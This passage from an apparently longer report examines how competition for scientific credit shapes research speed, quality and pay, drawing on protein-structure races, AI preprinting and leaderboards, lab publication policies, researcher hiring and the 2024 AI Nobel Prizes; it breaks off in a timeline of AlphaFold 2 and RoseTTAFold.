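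A better test of the motive uses scientists who have less reason to care about coming first. From the early 2000s, governments funded structural-genomics groups to map as many different kinds of protein as possible. These groups wrote papers about only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other scientists. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, whereas other scientists spent less time on the promising ones. Hill and Stein attributed this difference to competition, assuming that any hidden difficulty of promising proteins affected both kinds of team equally. The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work did fall somewhat as proteins became more promising. Either these proteins are a little harder in ways that molecular size doesn't capture, or the groups cared about priority too, in which case the comparison understates the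 effect of competition.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, because possible medical uses attract more competitors to the human ones. This comparison separates the desire for credit from other motives less well, since a scientist who wants a cure also has reason to hurry.

Finally, they ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. A random half read that a rival was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and the others read that this was unlikely. All were asked how long they would take to finish the project and which checks they would carry out before then, such as repeating the main experiment. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17.

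| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Just over 4 months (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Survey: likely and unlikely rival | 6 months (34%) | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

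The survey gave the largest estimate of time saved, but probably the least reliable one, because people found it easy to promise speed on an imaginary project. The effect does not seem limited to structural biologists. Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology but none in computing, and received more than 8,000 complete answers. In every field, people who expected a rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly all fields they planned fewer checks.

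### Faster papers and slower science

Structural-genomics groups had the least interest in winning races, and on average they uploaded a structure over a year sooner after the experiment than other scientists did. Some of the difference arose because they usually worked on smaller and simpler proteins. But they also rarely wrote papers, while most other scientists held back a structure until they had a draft ready to submit. The desire for credit may lead scientists to finish a promising project several months earlier, but also to withhold the results from everyone else while they write the paper.

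Rushed work can also delay later work that builds on it. A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, and a biologist who needs only that benefits from getting it early. Designing a drug takes more precision, and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories in the sample missed a commonly suggested threshold for the level of detail required. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. When somebody did improve one, the better version came out 3.1 years after the original on average, so a few months saved at the start could delay a drug designer by years.

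*Race to the Bottom* estimates that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at an estimated $120,000 per structure. The higher figure counts every repeat as a result of racing, which can't be right, because scientists also redo old structures when their equipment improves. Even the lower figure includes some of these repeats.

Early structural biologists had a custom that limited the damage from racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it solve the structure without competition. Growing the crystals was the uncertain step, where several attempts made success more likely, while the later work depended more on patience. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein argue that races do the most good in the uncertain stage and mostly cause haste afterwards.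 If that also holds for AI, extra labs should help more when nobody knows whether an approach will work than when they are all using the same known method.

### Preprints as timestamps

AI researchers respond to the fear of being scooped in almost the opposite way from structural biologists. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before a journal published them. Many AI researchers post a preprint as soon as they submit a paper, and some post it sooner.

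Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed fifteen people about preprinting, the practice of sharing papers before peer review. Most were doctoral students and professors. Eight worked in AI, four in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers, and three in both. Thirteen described a culture of fast production, with more researchers, more submissions and quickly changing technology. Several feared that someone would scoop them during a review process that could last a year or more. Three saw preprints as a way to record when they had an idea, which one of them called "putting a time stamp on the idea". Another participant recalled two very similar papers that appeared as preprints two days apart. Either team could have lost its claim by waiting for a conference to accept its paper.

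Posting a preprint announces a result sooner but doesn't make the research itself faster. It can still speed up the field, because other people can use the result months earlier. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints later appear in peer-reviewed venues, so most are ordinary papers that readers see sooner.

Preprints should also make a narrow defeat less damaging. In structural biology, most of the penalty for losing came through journals, and losers who followed within a month lost no citations. If AI papers worked the same way, neither of the teams that posted two days apart would have had much to fear. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often AI researchers get scooped or how much it hurts them, and readers in a crowded field may remember only one of two similar papers.

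Fear of rivals can also change what people work on. One doctoral student in AI recalled a time when researchers could spend a year on a good problem and make the work solid. Now, he said, they had to look for "low-hanging fruit" and either finish quickly or give up. If his experience is common, competition may lead researchers to publish small results sooner and delay difficult work, even as the number of papers rises. *Race to the Bottom* also mentions "salami slicing", in which scientists divide their work into ever smaller papers to claim credit for opening a line of research. A large number of conference submissions is therefore weak evidence that a field is making discoveries faster.

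The people Zhou and colleagues interviewed often gave reasons for publishing that had more to do with getting a job than with fame. One student said employers reading CVs took an interest in papers still under review, so a beginner with no preprint had little to show. Others mentioned applications for doctoral places, grants and permanent posts. One interviewee said people now needed at least three papers at leading conferences to get a job.

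Career pressure and the desire for prestige both make people publish quickly, but they are different motives. A student who needs a third paper to get a job can often use a result that someone else found first, if a conference accepts it, while a researcher who wants admiration for a discovery usually can't. The student might also stop hurrying after getting the job. If the job is at an AI company, part of the race to publish is a race for salaries that investors pay in the hope of profit, so that part would also weaken if investors lost that hope.

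### Leaderboards and the race for first place

A preprint shows who had an idea first, but much of the competition in AI is over whose system performs best. Leaderboards publicly rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tests or by the votes of people who compare their answers. The lab with the top model gets recognition from other researchers. Unlike credit for having an idea first, this recognition lasts only until someone releases a better model, so the race can start again every few months.

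Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, recruited mainly through the University of Waterloo in Canada, about how they use leaderboards that rank language models. The three who studied natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, described pressure to compare their work with the best current results. The four who worked in human-computer interaction or in computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Five participants had known little or nothing about the leaderboards. Seven chose their models mainly because colleagues recommended them. Participants generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

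This suggests that topping a leaderboard impresses a fairly narrow audience, although eight people from one university's network are too few to show how narrow. However, someone who builds language models probably cares most about the opinion of other language researchers, and may not care about an audience that never looks at rankings. The interviews were about choosing models and comparing results, so they can't show whether developers at frontier labs work faster to reach the top.

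Leaderboards can also lead people to pursue a high rank instead of a better system. Sadeghi and colleagues cite research showing that removing a tiny fraction of a leaderboard's votes can change which model comes first, and that people can manipulate rankings by voting strategically. They also cite an argument that constant comparison favours small, quick gains over riskier long-term work. A lab that spends a month tuning its model to a popular test may gain prestige without getting closer to any useful capability.

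### From protein structures to AI models

*Race to the Bottom* describes the conditions a field must meet for competition to have the effects Hill and Stein found. Researchers must agree in advance on which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. They must lose something by finishing second. And quality must come from steady work, because rushing does less harm where quality depends on a lucky breakthrough.

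Researchers in much of AI seem to know which results will earn credit, because the field has famous open problems and popular benchmarks. How much a researcher loses by finishing second is harder to judge, because a second AI model usually adds more to the first than a second paper on the same protein does. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour or checking an experiment for errors is steady work that takes time, like refining a protein structure, and a lab in a hurry can cut it short. Finding a new training method is more like a lucky breakthrough, and rushing may have little effect on its quality.

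A few scientists can decide to hurry a $120,000 protein project, but executives decide whether to spend the hundreds of millions of dollars that training a frontier model can cost. Researchers' hurry matters most in work they control, such as designing experiments, writing code and deciding when a result is ready. The Hill and Stein estimates probably apply best to small projects that researchers control, and least well to when a large training run happens.

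AI companies can also keep more of their work secret than structural biologists can. Structural biologists hide work in progress, but journals make them release the structure when they publish, and rivals can then use it. Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected data but not yet finished when a rival published. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded their structures. They often added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does, and they were more likely to use a method that starts from a similar known structure. In effect, their work became a follow-up to the rival's. An AI company can announce a result without releasing the method, so the loser learns that the goal is reachable but has much less to build on.

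A protein structure is also easier to check than an AI model. The archive publishes the same technical measures for every structure, so readers can see when a team has done poor work, yet scientists still rushed. Test scores capture only part of an AI model's quality, and some faults appear only after many people have used it. If colleagues can't easily see what a developer skipped, the developer loses less prestige by skipping it, and haste in AI may do more damage than it does in structural biology. Mistakes in AI also vary in how long they take to repair. A programmer may be able to fix a bug in an afternoon, but a mistake in the training data can force a lab to repeat the whole training run, much as a biologist has to grow new crystals.

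Given these differences, the protein results can give a rough idea of scale. If competition shortened a one-year AI project by the 11% to 20% that Hill and Stein found in the archive, it would save between six and ten weeks. That figure would be too high for a project held up by a shortage of chips. It could be too low as a measure of everything that prestige contributes, because the archive comparisons measure only the effect of more intense competition. We can't tell from them how long the work would take if nobody cared about credit, or whether anyone would have started it.

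## What AI researchers give up for credit and what employers pay for status

Scientists who accept a lower salary in order to publish show more convincingly that they value recognition over money than those who only say so. Economists have tried to measure how many scientists do this and how much pay they give up. Their estimates also suggest what should have happened when AI companies began to keep their best methods secret.

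### Biologists with several job offers

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, explained why permission to publish can either lower or raise scientists' pay. Scientists who value recognition will accept less money to get it. But a company whose scientists take part in open science also learns about outside discoveries earlier, which makes its own research more productive, and it may share the gain with them through higher pay. If companies that allow publishing still pay less, the pay scientists give up to publish must exceed their share of the gain.

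Comparing different scientists' salaries can hide the pay they give up to publish, because the best scientists earn more everywhere and also tend to work where they can publish.

| | Job that bans publishing | Job that allows publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $80,000 | $61,000 |
| Weaker scientist | $60,000 | $46,000 |

The stronger scientist gives up $19,000 a year to take the job that allows publishing, while the weaker one takes the job that bans it. An economist who sees only the salaries they accepted, $61,000 and $60,000, wrongly concludes that scientists give up no pay to publish.

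Stern got round the problem by asking biologists about all the offers they held at the same time. He surveyed people who were looking for permanent research jobs in 1998 and 1999, mostly at the end of a postdoctoral post. After leaving out those with a single offer, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers between them. He then estimated

ln(wᵢⱼ) = θᵢ + βSᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the salary in offer j to scientist i, and Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. The term θᵢ covers whatever affects all of one scientist's offers, such as ability, and εᵢⱼ covers everything else, so the estimate of β comes only from differences between offers to the same person. It was −0.27, meaning jobs that allowed publishing paid about 24% less, or $14,000 a year on a salary of $60,000. When Stern left out θᵢ and compared salaries across all offers, β was 0.03 and statistically indistinguishable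 from zero.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on roughly a dozen jobs that banned publishing. Stern had usable salary data for only 123 offers, and more than nine in ten jobs allowed publishing. When he left out university posts, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. Using a different measure, he did find a similar pattern even among non-academic jobs, where those with the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20% less than those with the weakest.

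Biologists may have accepted some of the pay discount in exchange for freedom rather than recognition. Jobs that encouraged publication also tended to let them continue their own projects, which a scientist can enjoy even if no one else learns of the results. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 ranked the best-paid job first for flexibility in choosing projects.

### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

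The amount of pay people would give up to publish varies widely around the average. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any salary. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay.

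For a related paper, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in how much they allowed publishing. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Hypothetical answers are less reliable than real job offers, since nobody loses money by giving a wrong one. But they reveal the preferences of people who never receive two comparable offers and so are missing from Stern's data.

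These surveys make Stern's result somewhat puzzling. Suppose 100 scientists are looking for work, 35 of them don't care about publishing, and ten of the 100 jobs forbid it. The employers that forbid publishing could fill all ten jobs from the 35 without paying extra. They would have to pay more only if they wanted particular scientists who do care about publishing, or had more than 35 jobs to fill. Stern's discount may therefore reflect competition for particular scientists, or it may be due to chance in a small sample.

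The most able scientists seem to care most about publishing. Those who thought highly of their own ability, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm can keep its research secret cheaply by hiring scientists who don't mind not publishing, but that these scientists may be less able. This matters for AI because a few exceptional researchers may have a large effect on the pace of progress.

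However, Sauermann and Roach found that able scientists cost more to hire even when they are allowed to publish. So scientists who demand to publish aren't necessarily indifferent to money.

Publishing can also be an investment. A scientist who accepts $14,000 less for three years gives up $42,000. If the resulting papers lead to a job that pays $20,000 more for ten years, the scientist has a net gain of $158,000 and may not have cared about recognition. Stern allowed for promotion prospects and stock options, but no survey of first jobs can measure everything a reputation might later bring.

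Researchers also sort themselves into careers by what they value. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities. Because of this sorting, the difference between academic and industrial pay overstates what academics give up. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found a difference of 28%, which fell to 13% after allowing for personal characteristics and for who chooses each career. The researchers an AI company recruits from universities probably mind secrecy less, on average, than those who stay.

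### When AI companies changed their publication rules

In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research and a recent hire from Carnegie Mellon University, announced that the company's AI researchers could publish. Apple's first AI paper appeared the same month. People in the field had long complained that Apple's secrecy cut it off from other researchers and made recruitment harder. The change suggests that Apple thought enough good researchers cared about publishing for secrecy to hurt its recruitment, although it may also have wanted the earlier access to outside ideas that Stern described.

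OpenAI, by contrast, began to publish less about its work. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. If AI researchers valued publication as much as Stern's biologists seemed to, a lab that stopped allowing it would have to raise pay by about 31% to make up for the 24% discount, or expect to lose people. But OpenAI grew from a few hundred employees to several thousand within about three years.

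This growth doesn't prove that researchers were indifferent to publishing. Pay at leading AI companies rose by far more than 31% over the period, and the increase could easily have included compensation for secrecy without anyone noticing. Some people mentioned publication when they left. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very powerful AI, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. But he also wanted to influence policy and be more independent, so his case fits mission and autonomy better than prestige.

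Publication had been a large part of Google DeepMind's appeal, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had tightened its rules. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the same report who could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper today. That 2017 paper described the design behind most current language models, including those of Google's competitors. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former researcher complains,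 as much about mission as about credit, that the company now cares more about products than about sharing results for the public good.

Researchers can easily lose priority during a six-month delay, because a rival can post the same result as a preprint first. In structural biology, teams that came second received about a fifth fewer citations on average. If something similar holds in AI, DeepMind was asking its staff to risk some of the credit for their work.

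Some evidence suggests that this hurt the lab. Zeki, a company that tracks where technical specialists work, found that DeepMind became worse at attracting and keeping talent at about the time the rules became stricter. Zeki's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the training methods of their best models secret, so few of the 39% who went to those two companies can have moved mainly to publish such methods.

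An earlier report in Fortune (2026) also described stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at DeepMind, and said that Google's models could no longer compete with the best American ones. One person quoted in the report said Google usually reacts to poor results with a large reorganisation, in which teams can lose computing power. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), DeepMind was the only major lab not preparing for a stock-market listing, so rivals could also offer staff shares that they might soon be able to sell.

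Wanting to work at the leading lab is partly a desire for prestige. A researcher who leaves DeepMind because its models have fallen behind may still be seeking recognition, but for working on the best model rather than for writing papers. Comparing DeepMind staff whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues whose papers didn't could show whether publication in particular mattered. The comparison would need care because the embargo most affected specialists in generative AI, who also received the largest outside offers.

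### DeepSeek and the respect of other engineers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has linked openness to recognition more directly than almost any other head of an AI company. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models. He said engineers get "a great sense of accomplishment" when others build on their work, and contributing to open source "earns us respect". He promised that DeepSeek would not become closed.

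Liang may have been thinking of respect for China as well as for his staff. In the same interview he argued that Chinese companies had lived off other people's innovations for three decades and should begin to contribute. Fortune (2025) reported that colleagues thought neither wealth nor fame motivated him, while peers recalled that he wanted the respect of the American-dominated technology world. Wanting to raise a country's standing is closer to loyalty than to a scientist's desire for personal credit, although admiration from foreign engineers satisfies both.

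Openness also had commercial advantages. An unknown company gets attention by giving away a good model, and developers who build on it may become customers. The kuber.studio blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* argues that cheap, open models attract users worldwide to DeepSeek's technology and establish it as a standard. It also quotes Liang as saying that openness and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together. If so, the company offered its staff recognition as well as pay, at little extra cost.

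Staff got other things too. 中国新闻周刊's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), a Chinese news magazine's profile of Liang, interviewed Chi Yu, a doctoral student who joined the company as a research intern in July 2023 because he wanted to help build a large model from scratch. He led the early work on its software for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, without interference or performance targets. The company had so few employees that each had a great deal of computing power. Chi also said that the pay was better than at many competitors. Someone who joined for these reasons was not making a sacrifice to get credit.

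In 2026 DeepSeek ended its policy of taking no outside money. Between April and June it raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*. By October investors had committed another 100 billion, and the company was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. Liang had become the richest founder of an AI company, according to Fortune (2026).

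A transcript of Liang's four-hour talk to investors circulated that summer. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. In the transcript, he says that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needs to make money. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported that he also told the investors the company would probably keep its most advanced models open.

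Liang Wenfeng told investors that keeping the team together was the company's only core interest, according to the annotated translation in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026). He said the financing had greatly reduced the risk of departures because staff had received large grants of options, which give them the right to buy shares at a set price. He thought less senior people would stay even with fewer options because they were "not all in it for money". He also recalled that the team was unhappy when he set a high price for one model, and that everyone was pleased when he cut it by three quarters. Staff with options would normally want more revenue, so their reaction suggests that they cared about how many people used their work. However, this is a founder's account of his own team, given to investors, and people who wanted AI to benefit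 the world would have been just as pleased with the price cut.

The timing of departures from DeepSeek suggests that options did more than openness to keep researchers there. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026), an article from the investment news service PEdaily, names four researchers who left between November 2025 and April 2026. Luo Fuli went to run an AI lab at Xiaomi, Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company, and the other two joined Tencent and ByteDance. Few departures have become public since the first financing. DeepSeek published its models and methods both before and after that date, so openness can't explain the change, but the options can. Investors also had new reasons not to poach researchers, because Liang had asked them not to and many now owned part of the company.

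Openness may still help explain why so many people stayed before the options arrived. 冯 reports that turnover among core researchers was never especially high, judging by the names on DeepSeek's papers. But working conditions could explain this equally well, since the company had no compulsory overtime or formal performance targets and gave promising ideas the resources they needed.

DeepSeek has mostly kept its promise to stay open. 孔 notes that, after news of the financing broke, the company's official channel kept posting only about models, open source and technical reports. But on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could keep its strongest future models closed. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with the best open and closed ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.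 If a model equals the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release it for download only after showing that it remains safely below a danger threshold.

The policy will restrict openness most when DeepSeek catches up with its competitors, which is also when giving a model away would cost it the most money. The policy's stated reason is safety, and a company worried about misuse would choose much the same rule. DeepSeek could still publish the methods behind a closed model. If it withheld those too, without a safety reason, Liang's claim that openness is worthwhile for the respect it earns would look much weaker.

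### The hiring contest of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to build a new AI group quickly by hiring from its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks, several prominent OpenAI researchers had joined Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Lucas Beyer, who moved with two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that the three had received $100 million bonuses.

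Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly refused an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted when the company doubled it. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta two months later, on terms that neither side published.

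A researcher who refuses a $100 million offer gives up at most the difference between the offer and what they would lose by leaving. If they would lose shares worth $80 million, the sacrifice is at most $20 million, and it disappears if the shares rise enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that many of his employees had rejected Meta's approaches because they believed in the company's mission. But Anthropic's valuation also roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so an employee who cared only about money could have made the same choice.

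Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting asked to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible. The request for chips is weak evidence of motive, since a curious researcher can use computing power to answer more questions and an ambitious one can use it to produce a result that smaller labs can't match. The request to manage few people is more informative, since large teams usually bring managers status inside a company. These researchers seem to have cared more about their own technical work than about that status, whether for the work's own sake or for the credit it would bring.

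Good colleagues also attract researchers, because they make a researcher more productive and their approval is worth having. At least two people who moved from OpenAI to Meta returned within weeks, presumably giving up a great deal of money. They may have missed their colleagues, disliked the new organisation or wanted to be at the lab they thought would win.

Companies can afford such offers because researchers' pay is a small part of their costs. According to Wu's translation, Liang told investors that American labs spend far more on computing power than on salaries, even when salaries reach $100 million. If a lab spends $20 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes its computing 1% more efficient saves it $200 million a year. A company may therefore be paying a famous researcher only for expected results, not for fame. To show that it was paying for status, one would have to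 find an equally able but unknown researcher who received a much lower offer.

Because salaries are a small share of a lab's costs, researchers' willingness to accept lower pay can also speed up the lab only so much. If salaries are a tenth of costs and researchers would work for 24% less in exchange for recognition, total costs fall by 2.4%. In the earlier model of a race between labs, with costs that rise moderately with speed (k = 2), the result would then arrive about nine days sooner in a one-year race. If the desire for credit speeds up AI much more than this, it must do so by making people work harder, choose better problems or press for an earlier release, and salaries are weak evidence about any of these.

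### Start-ups founded on a reputation

Investors have paid billions of dollars for the reputations of individual researchers. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 ImageNet paper, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, although it had no product. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded with several well-known researchers, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing anything.

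These investors were betting mainly on people. A famous founder can also recruit other good researchers much more easily than an equally able but unknown one. Scientific prestige is therefore worth money, so even somebody who wants only money has good reason to pursue it.

The transformer paper shows how publishing can hurt an employer. All eight of its authors eventually left Google, and seven of them founded companies. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer, from his start-up, Character.AI. Companies have reason to keep a breakthrough secret because publishing it gives competitors the method and shows investors whom to back. The second reason exists only because credit is valuable.

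Some researchers find out what their reputation is worth to investors before they leave their jobs. A recruiter told 冯 that senior employees of large Chinese technology companies often use intermediaries to ask how much venture investors would give them. They resign if the figure is high enough and otherwise keep their well-paid jobs. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen language models at Alibaba, and Hu Han, a former leading scientist at Tencent, were among those who founded companies in 2026. The recruiter's account suggests that wealth determines when many such people leave, though it doesn't describe Lin's or Hu's own motives.

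Other founders and early employees may simply like start-ups. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes research by Roach and Sauermann which found that some able PhD graduates seemed willing to accept lower pay to work at one. The stated aim of Sutskever's company is to build safe superintelligence without the distraction of selling products. When he refused to sell the company to Meta in 2025, he may have wanted to protect that mission, stay in charge or hold out for a higher valuation.

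### Credit inside closed labs

Employees of secretive labs can win recognition without publishing their methods. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed almost nothing about how the company built the model, but it listed contributors by area of work and named people who led particular parts. Jakub Pachocki appeared as overall lead for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Altman praised him publicly at the time, and in 2024 he became OpenAI's chief scientist.

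Reputations also spread by word of mouth and on social media. In 2024 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that Sholto Douglas, then at Google, had been in the field for only a year and a half but that people in AI knew how important he was to Google's Gemini models. ChinaTalk repeats the remark in a note to its interview with Liang. Douglas had earned admiration at a competing company for work that Google had not fully described, and outsiders had no paper to judge it by.

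Very long lists of contributors are a poor substitute for authorship. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000 people, so a place on the list revealed little about what anyone had done. DeepSeek lists its contributors alphabetically by first name within each role and puts an asterisk next to those who have left. Recruiters can use such a list to find people to approach, and journalists have used DeepSeek's to count departures.

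Titles can make up for some of this loss. Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new group in July 2025, and two of the researchers who left DeepSeek took jobs leading a lab or its scientific work. DeepSeek's research staff has almost no ranks between Liang and the researchers, and 冯 thinks this shortage of senior titles is one reason so few of its employees have founded companies.

These substitutes also reduce what employers must pay for secrecy. *The Price of Silence* suggests that scientists who publish mainly for recognition might accept patents instead, if their peers admire patents. A well-known model can serve the same purpose. An AI researcher who cares a great deal about prestige may therefore give up papers without asking for more money. A researcher who wants to add to public knowledge may ask for more, even while caring little about prestige, because no title or famous product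 makes up for an unpublished result.

Closed labs can't easily provide priority. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without fully explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training a comparable model, R1. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He was claiming priority for work his company had chosen to keep secret, and outsiders could not check the claim. Most later papers on the technique cite DeepSeek because it published its method.

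Researchers who know this have a reason to press for publication or, if their employer refuses, for an early release of the model. A release puts a public date on their achievement, even if the method stays secret, and often gives people outside the company their first chance to credit them.

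## The 2024 Nobel Prizes and the disputes over who deserved them

There is no Nobel Prize in computing, so AI researchers long had little reason to hope for the most famous award in science. On consecutive days in October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced two Nobel Prizes for work on AI. One of the winners, Demis Hassabis, runs the frontier lab Google DeepMind.

### What the Academy rewarded

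The physics prize went to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for work on artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple linked units, or nodes, and learn from examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) credited each man with one main invention. Hopfield's network, published in 1982, stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Each node sᵢ is either 0 or 1, and each pair of nodes has a weight wᵢⱼ. The network's energy, summed over all pairs, is

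E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The nodes update one at a time. A node becomes 1 if its weights to the nodes that are 1 add up to more than zero, and otherwise becomes 0. These updates never raise the energy. Suppose four nodes must store the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0. The weights are +1 between any two of the first three nodes and −1 between each of them and the fourth. If the network starts from the damaged copy 1, 1, 0, 0, its energy is −1. The third node's weights to the first two add up to +2, so it becomes 1, the energy falls to −3, and the network stays in the correct pattern. Physicists often use the same formula for the energy of a magnet, which helps to explain why a physics committee took an interest.

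Hinton, with Terrence Sejnowski and others, extended this network into the Boltzmann machine between 1983 and 1985. The machine gives each state a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is an artificial temperature, and it learns by adjusting the weights until the patterns it generates resemble its training examples. It was of limited practical use at first, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). In the 2000s Hinton used a simpler version to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time. Many researchers had thought training such networks was infeasible. Other training methods have since replaced this one.

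Half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins, and half to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for predicting the structures of existing ones. In 2003 Baker's group made Top7, a protein with a shape not then known in nature. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) measures progress in prediction by scores in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. On the hardest proteins, the best average score was below 40 out of 100 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 90 in 2020, which is roughly the accuracy of an experiment.

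### Three places for 34 authors

Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, at most three people can share a prize, and the dead are not eligible. The statutes let each awarding body decide whether an institution can win, but the science prizes have always gone to individuals.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021), the AlphaFold 2 paper, has 34 authors and marks 19 of them as equal contributors. Two of the 19 won the Nobel Prize. Andrew Senior, the first author of the paper on the original AlphaFold, did not, and neither did Brian Kuhlman, the first author of the Top7 paper. In its account, the Academy acknowledges that nobody could have made these advances without the structures that laboratories had spent decades adding to the Protein Data Bank.

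The three-person limit explains less about who was left out of the physics prize, because the Academy named only two laureates. It could have added Sejnowski or the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, but not both.

A possible Nobel Prize should therefore motivate the leaders of a large AI team much more than its other members. If the Academy had drawn lots among the 19 equal contributors, each would have had about a one-in-ten chance. It chose the project's leader and the head of the company, so a junior engineer's chance was probably close to zero. But leaders decide what a lab works on and how much computing power a project gets. In the earlier race model, prestige adds directly to the prize for winning only when leaders want it for themselves. Hassabis's share of the money was 2.75 million kronor, roughly a quarter of a million dollars. That can hardly matter much to someone who sold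 his company to Google, so if the Nobel Prize attracts people like him, it must be for the prestige.

The statutes also require a written work to be published before it can win, so a lab leader who wants a Nobel Prize has a reason to publish a method that the company might prefer to keep secret.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

After proving that AlphaFold 2 worked, DeepMind took more than seven months to explain the method in detail. In the meantime, Baker's group built a rival, RoseTTAFold.

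| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | News of AlphaFold 2's success at CASP becomes public |
| 1 December 2020 | DeepMind describes the system in a short talk and promises a paper and software |
| 11 May 2021 | *Nature* receives DeepMind's paper |
| 15 May 2021 | A public testing service begins to evaluate RoseTTAFold |
| June 2021 | Baker's group posts a preprint and opens a server that anyone can use |
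| 12 July 2021 | *Nature* accepts DeepMind's paper |
| 15 July 2021 | *Nature* and *Science* publish the two papers, and DeepMind releases its code |

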